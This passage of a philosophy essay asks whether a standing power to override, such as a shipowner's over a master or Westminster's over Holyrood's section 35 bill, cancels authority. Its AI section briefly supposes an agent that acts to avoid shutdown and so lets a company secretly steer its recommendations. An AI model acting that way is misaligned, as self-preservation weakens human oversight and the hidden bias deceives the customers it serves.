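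So Jones's decision explains the act, but Black had the final say. John Martin Fischer, in *Responsibility and Control* (1982), agreed with Frankfurt that a person can be responsible without having control. A supporter of the division argument can therefore credit a ship's master for twenty years of well-planned routes and still deny that he had the final say over any of them.

Philosophers still disagree about whether Frankfurt's example works. Some think that something counts as an action only if the person could have refrained from it. In *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* (2000), Kadri Vihvelin called the debate a dead end and complained that it had become stuck on the metaphysical questions Frankfurt hoped to avoid. The question of who had the final say is easier to answer, because Black would have got his way whatever free will turns out to be.

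Suppose a shipowner is like Black. In every storm he wants the master to take a particular route, and he tracks the ship on a screen, ready to phone if the master chooses another. By extraordinary luck, the master chooses the owner's route every time for twenty years, and the owner never calls. A second owner has the same contract and is just as able to phone, but he doesn't care which route his ship takes, and he never calls either.

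Both owners have the same unused power, and both masters have the same record. But the first master couldn't have taken his ship any other way, while the second master's decision determined the route in every storm. The defender's claim fits the first ship much better than the second, whose owner had no goal about the route for the master to serve. So an unused power doesn't by itself show who settled a matter, which also depends on what its holder would have done if the other party had chosen differently.

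A defender can reply that the second master was only lucky in his employer. If the owner came to prefer northern routes, the master would no longer decide the route.

### The doorkeeper

This reply draws support from Pettit's view that someone with the power to interfere in other people's choices dominates them even without using it. Pettit compares the holder of such a power to a doorkeeper who lets people go through any open door they like, but could shut any door. Pettit thinks these people aren't free, because the doorkeeper is ultimately in charge.

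Kolodny objects that Pettit's view makes people unfree because of things that merely might happen, and calls it "possibilism". Pettit replies by distinguishing between it being possible *for* someone to interfere now and it being possible only *that* someone will become able to. A shipowner whose contract lets him dictate the route has power over the ship's master today. An owner who has given up control of the route by contract might persuade the master to accept a different contract next year, but has no such power until then. Pettit counts only the first owner as dominating the master. The chance that the second owner will gain this power is worth worrying about only to the extent that it is likely.

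The political philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer put much more weight on how likely interference is. Moen (2023) explains in *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality* that they consider a person unfree to do something only if somebody prevents him from doing it. His overall freedom depends on which combinations of actions he can perform one after another, and a higher probability of interference reduces it.

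Take two masters whose owners can both dictate the route. The first owner has a 1 per cent chance of overriding the master in any storm, whatever route he picks, and the second has a 50 per cent chance. If each storm is independent of the others, ten storms give these results:

| Chance of override in each storm | Choices expected to stand, out of 10 | Chance that all 10 stand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 9.9 | about 90 per cent |
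| 50 per cent | 5 | about 0.1 per cent |

By Carter and Kramer's measure, the first master has far more freedom, because he can plan a whole season of routes and expect to carry out nearly all of them. Pettit would say both masters are dominated. He allows that the second has more to worry about, but in his view the first also has a complaint about his owner's power, and that complaint would remain even if the owner were less likely to use it.

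Counting overrides can mislead, though. Suppose a ship's master and the ship's owner disagree about the route in 50 storms out of 100, and the owner always overrides a route he dislikes. After years of angry phone calls, the master starts choosing the route he thinks the owner wants, and guesses wrong only once in the next 100 storms. The override rate has fallen from 50 per cent to 1 per cent, but the ship still never takes a route the owner opposes.

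Pettit objects that theories like Carter and Kramer's allow people to free themselves in this way, by ingratiating themselves with the powerful. Kramer answers this well with an example that Moen recounts, in which a bully called Barry won't let Ernest eat an apple until Ernest has spent some time flattering him. The flattery doesn't give Ernest a new freedom, because he was always free to eat the apple later if he flattered Barry first. Barry has removed every course of action in which Ernest eats the apple without flattering him. Likewise, the master who guesses what his owner wants still can't take the routes the owner would forbid. The relevant probability is that of an override if he chose differently, which is still 100 per cent for any route the owner dislikes.

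The two sides are closer than they first appear. Pettit accepts that domination varies with how much the powerful person would lose by interfering, and even with how agreeable they find it. Someone who hates interfering is less likely to do it. Moen argues that, in practice, the legal protection Pettit wants is hard to distinguish from the protection that would promote freedom as Carter and Kramer understand it.

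But they are all writing about freedom, and the defender's claim is about authority. To connect the two, a defender needs the premise that nobody's decision settles a matter if someone else could have changed it. Then a trial judge would have no authority, because an appeal court can reverse her, and the appeal court would have none either if a higher court could reverse it. Only someone whom nobody could overrule would have authority, and many legal systems may have no such person. A defender can avoid this by limiting the premise to overrides "at will", since an appeal court can't reverse a judge whenever it likes. But then the claim depends on how free the controller is to intervene, as well as on whether it has the power to.

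### Rank instead of power

Kolodny objects to subordination rather than domination. On his account, as Pettit explains it, greater power makes one person another's superior only if it affects how they deal with each other. The stronger party might use the power or welcome having it, or the weaker might show fear of it or gratitude that it isn't used. An owner who regrets his power and a master who shrugs it off would therefore have no relation of subordination, although Pettit would still call it domination.

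Pettit sees a weakness in the view that subordination is the only problem. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, the law gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora. On that view, Torvald could solve the problem by being entirely well disposed towards her and wishing he had no such power. But Nora would still depend on his goodwill, and Pettit argues that only changing the law can deal with that.

Kolodny's account is more useful for telling one power to override from another. He holds that certain factors "temper" an inequality of power, making it less objectionable or not objectionable at all. The inequality may be brief, apply in few contexts or be easy to escape. The parties may also be equals in some deeper respect, or rules that treat them as equals may govern the relationship. A shipowner's power over the route ends with the voyage and doesn't extend to the master's home, and a master with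 other job offers can leave. A slaveholder's power over a slave has none of these limits.

Subordination doesn't rule out authority, at least as Kolodny uses the word. For him, authority is a kind of power that rests on people's habits and has become routine in their relationship. If the owner and crew have treated the master's choice of route as final for twenty years, that routine could itself have given the master authority over the route, whatever the contract allows the owner to do.

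### A parliament that another parliament can overrule

Scotland is a good test of whether authority can exist under a standing power to override. The Scotland Act 1998 created the Scottish Parliament, which can make laws on any subject that the Act doesn't reserve to the UK Parliament at Westminster. But section 28(7) preserves Westminster's power to make laws for Scotland, even on devolved subjects. Westminster could legally repeal any Scottish statute without showing that anything was wrong with it.

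The Act also gives a UK minister, the Secretary of State, a narrower power. Section 35, which Haldane (2023) quotes in full in *Opinion of Lady Haldane*, lets the minister stop a Scottish bill from going for Royal Assent, the formal step that makes it law. He can do this if he has reasonable grounds to believe that the bill would conflict with international obligations, defence or national security. He can also do it if the bill modifies the law as it applies to reserved matters and he has reasonable grounds to believe that this would adversely affect how that law operates. He must give reasons and normally has four weeks to act after the bill passes. If he tells Holyrood that he won't intervene, he generally can't change his mind.

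Nobody used this power until January 2023. The previous month, the Scottish Parliament had voted by 86 to 39 to make it easier for people to change their legal gender. Its bill lowered the minimum age from 18 to 16, removed the need for a diagnosis of gender dysphoria and reduced the time an applicant must have lived in the acquired gender from two years to generally three months. The Secretary of State blocked it on 17 January. His reasons included the bill's effects on equality law and the difficulty of having two systems for gender recognition within the UK.

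The Scottish ministers challenged the order in the Court of Session. Their lawyer, the Lord Advocate, said both sides accepted that the bill was within Holyrood's powers. She argued that Westminster had meant section 35 only as a "long stop", and that if the order stood, the minister could veto any Scottish bill whose policy he disliked.

Lady Haldane ruled against the Scottish ministers in December 2023, rejecting all their grounds of challenge: error of law, irrationality, irrelevant considerations and inadequate reasons (Foran, *Section 35 and the Separation of Powers*, 2023). SPICe Spotlight's *Court of Session decision on the use of section 35* (2023) reports that she found the conditions for an order met, and could not conclude from the evidence before her that it was based on a policy dispute.

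Holyrood lost the bill, at least as it stood, but kept a good deal of authority. The order didn't take away its power to legislate on gender recognition or to pass other laws. If Holyrood reconsidered the bill and approved it again, the order would lapse, although the minister would have another four weeks to make a new one. In Rescher's terms, section 35 gives the minister only negative control, because he can use it to block a Scottish bill but not to write one.

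A Scottish law doesn't get its force from the minister's permission, though a defender of the division argument could say that Holyrood makes law only when he permits it. If he had missed the four-week deadline, he could not have used section 35 to stop the bill. He had to act because Holyrood's vote would otherwise have led to a law that people had to obey. The police may also have to act to stop a burglar from taking a television, but if they don't, his decision to take it still doesn't make it his.

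Section 28(7) is a harder test than section 35 because it sets no conditions. Even so, Scottish courts and citizens must follow a Scottish statute until Westminster repeals it, and can't disregard it just because Westminster might. If authority is a power to change what people are obliged to do, Holyrood has it despite Westminster's standing power to override its statutes.

The conditions in section 35 may also protect Holyrood less than they seem to. The Institute for Government's *The use of Section 35 of the Scotland Act* explains that Lady Haldane asked whether the minister had reasons and whether they were rational. A minister can pass that test more easily than he can persuade a judge that his reasons are correct. If nearly any bill could give him a rational worry about some reserved matter, he could override Holyrood almost at will.

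### Powers that the giver can't take back

An ordinary principal can usually end an agent's authority at any time, even if he promised not to, though he may then owe her damages for breaking the promise. In law, she still has actual authority until he ends it. If a standing power to override cancelled authority, the standard legal example of delegated authority would not be authority.

A lender's power over a borrower's property is more secure than an agent's authority because the borrower generally can't revoke it. In *Hunt v. Rousmanier's Administrators* (1823), a borrower had given a lender a power of attorney to sell his shares in two ships if he didn't repay the loan. The borrower died still owing money. Chief Justice John Marshall explained that the borrower could not have revoked this power while he lived, but that it ended with his death because the lender had no interest in the ships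 themselves, only a power to sell the shares in the borrower's name.

During the borrower's life, nobody could take away the lender's power at will, so he had what the defender of the division argument says real authority requires. But he held the power for his own benefit and didn't have to follow the borrower's instructions about whether to sell, so he wasn't under the borrower's control in that matter. An irrevocable power of this kind is therefore not a counterexample to the weak claim. It shows that the law treats whether a power is secure as a separate question from whether it exists. The restaurant buyer's power to sign for an oven was much less secure than the lender's power to sell the ships, but the contract she signed was just as binding.

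### Switching off an AI agent

Some recent writing on artificial intelligence separates the power to revoke someone's authority from the power to stop them acting. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) divides AI agents into two forms. An agent is "delegated" if somebody holds a mandate over it, which is a record, revocable by that person, of what the agent may do on their behalf. It is "autonomous" if nobody retains such authority over how it pursues its goals, even if somebody originally gave it those goals. A self-driving car is delegated in this sense if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip.

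Ferreira holds that being able to shut an agent down doesn't amount to a mandate. A software company that runs an agent on its computers for a customer can switch the agent off, but only the customer can authorise the agent to act in her name or withdraw that authorisation. An autonomous agent can also have an owner who can shut it down, and Ferreira thinks every agent should have such an owner so that somebody is accountable for it.

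In this scheme, a revocable mandate gives the agent its authority, so the power to revoke the mandate can't also cancel that authority. But this follows from how a purely theoretical paper defines authority, so it doesn't refute anyone who defines it differently. The point about shutdown is more persuasive because it also holds for people. For example, the kidnapped judge's captors could stop her work without gaining any of her authority.

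The distinction is harder to maintain if the holder of the switch can use it to make threats. If an AI agent acts to avoid being shut down, the company can control its recommendations by threatening to switch it off unless it recommends the company's own products. The company has no mandate or authority to do this, and the customer may not know about it. A power that can only stop an agent may therefore give its holder more control than Ferreira's categories suggest, though not more authority.

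### Which overrides leave authority standing

*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on interrupting AI agents, asks who should hold the power to stop them, what should trigger it, what steps the holder must follow, how others can contest it and who is liable for a wrongful stop. Similar questions separate the powers that people and institutions hold over one another:

| Override | Scope | Conditions | Cost to the holder | Who can challenge it |
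|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner dictates the ship's route | Any route that is safe | None | A phone call | Nobody |
| Principal revokes an agent's authority | Future acts only | The agent must have notice | Possibly damages | The agent, if it breaks a contract |
| Minister makes a section 35 order | Bills that affect certain subjects | Reasonable grounds, stated reasons and a deadline | A public dispute | The Scottish ministers, in court |
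| Westminster repeals a Scottish law | Any Scottish law | None in law | Passing an Act | Voters, at an election |
| Appeal court reverses a judge | The case under appeal | An appeal, usually on a point of law | A hearing and a reasoned judgment | A higher court, if there is one |

Scope matters on every account of authority, because a power to override some decisions leaves the others unaffected. The owner can dictate the route, but SOLAS bars the owner from interfering with the master's decisions about safety. The other features matter more on some accounts than on others.

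If authority is a fact about whose choice prevails, the cost of an override often matters most. An owner who can change the route with a phone call will probably do it more often than one who must first pay for a surveyor's report. Conditions and accountability also help if they discourage overrides. None of these needs to make an override impossible, since a master who faces a 1 per cent chance of one keeps nearly all his effective authority. But an owner like Black, who would have blocked every other choice, leaves the master no effective authority over the route even if he never intervenes.

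On the view that authority is a normative power, a party has authority if its decisions take effect before anyone approves them. If the restaurant owner must sign every contract himself, the buyer can only propose an oven, however often he accepts her proposals. If she can sign, she has authority until he revokes it, even if he could easily do so. The same test separates authority from permission in the case of the yacht's master. A guest whom the yacht's owner allows to choose the route may have only permission, because the crew don't have to follow the guest's orders. If the master's contract and position oblige the crew to steer the route he picks until the owner countermands it, he has authority over the route, even though the owner can phone to overrule him. That authority comes from his contract and position rather than from the owner's twenty years of silence.

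The defender's claim is strongest if authority means self-government, and then accountability matters most. By Pettit's standard, the master doesn't govern himself in choosing routes if the owner can override him at will and answers to nobody, even if the owner never phones. By Wolff's standard, the master is autonomous as long as he makes up his own mind about each storm, whatever the owner could do. But Pettit's standard is closer to what people usually mean when they complain of being at somebody's mercy. The owner could meet much of that complaint by agreeing to give reasons for any override and to let the master take disputes to an arbitrator. The master would then depend less on the owner's goodwill, even if the owner would never have phoned and the ship's routes stayed the same.
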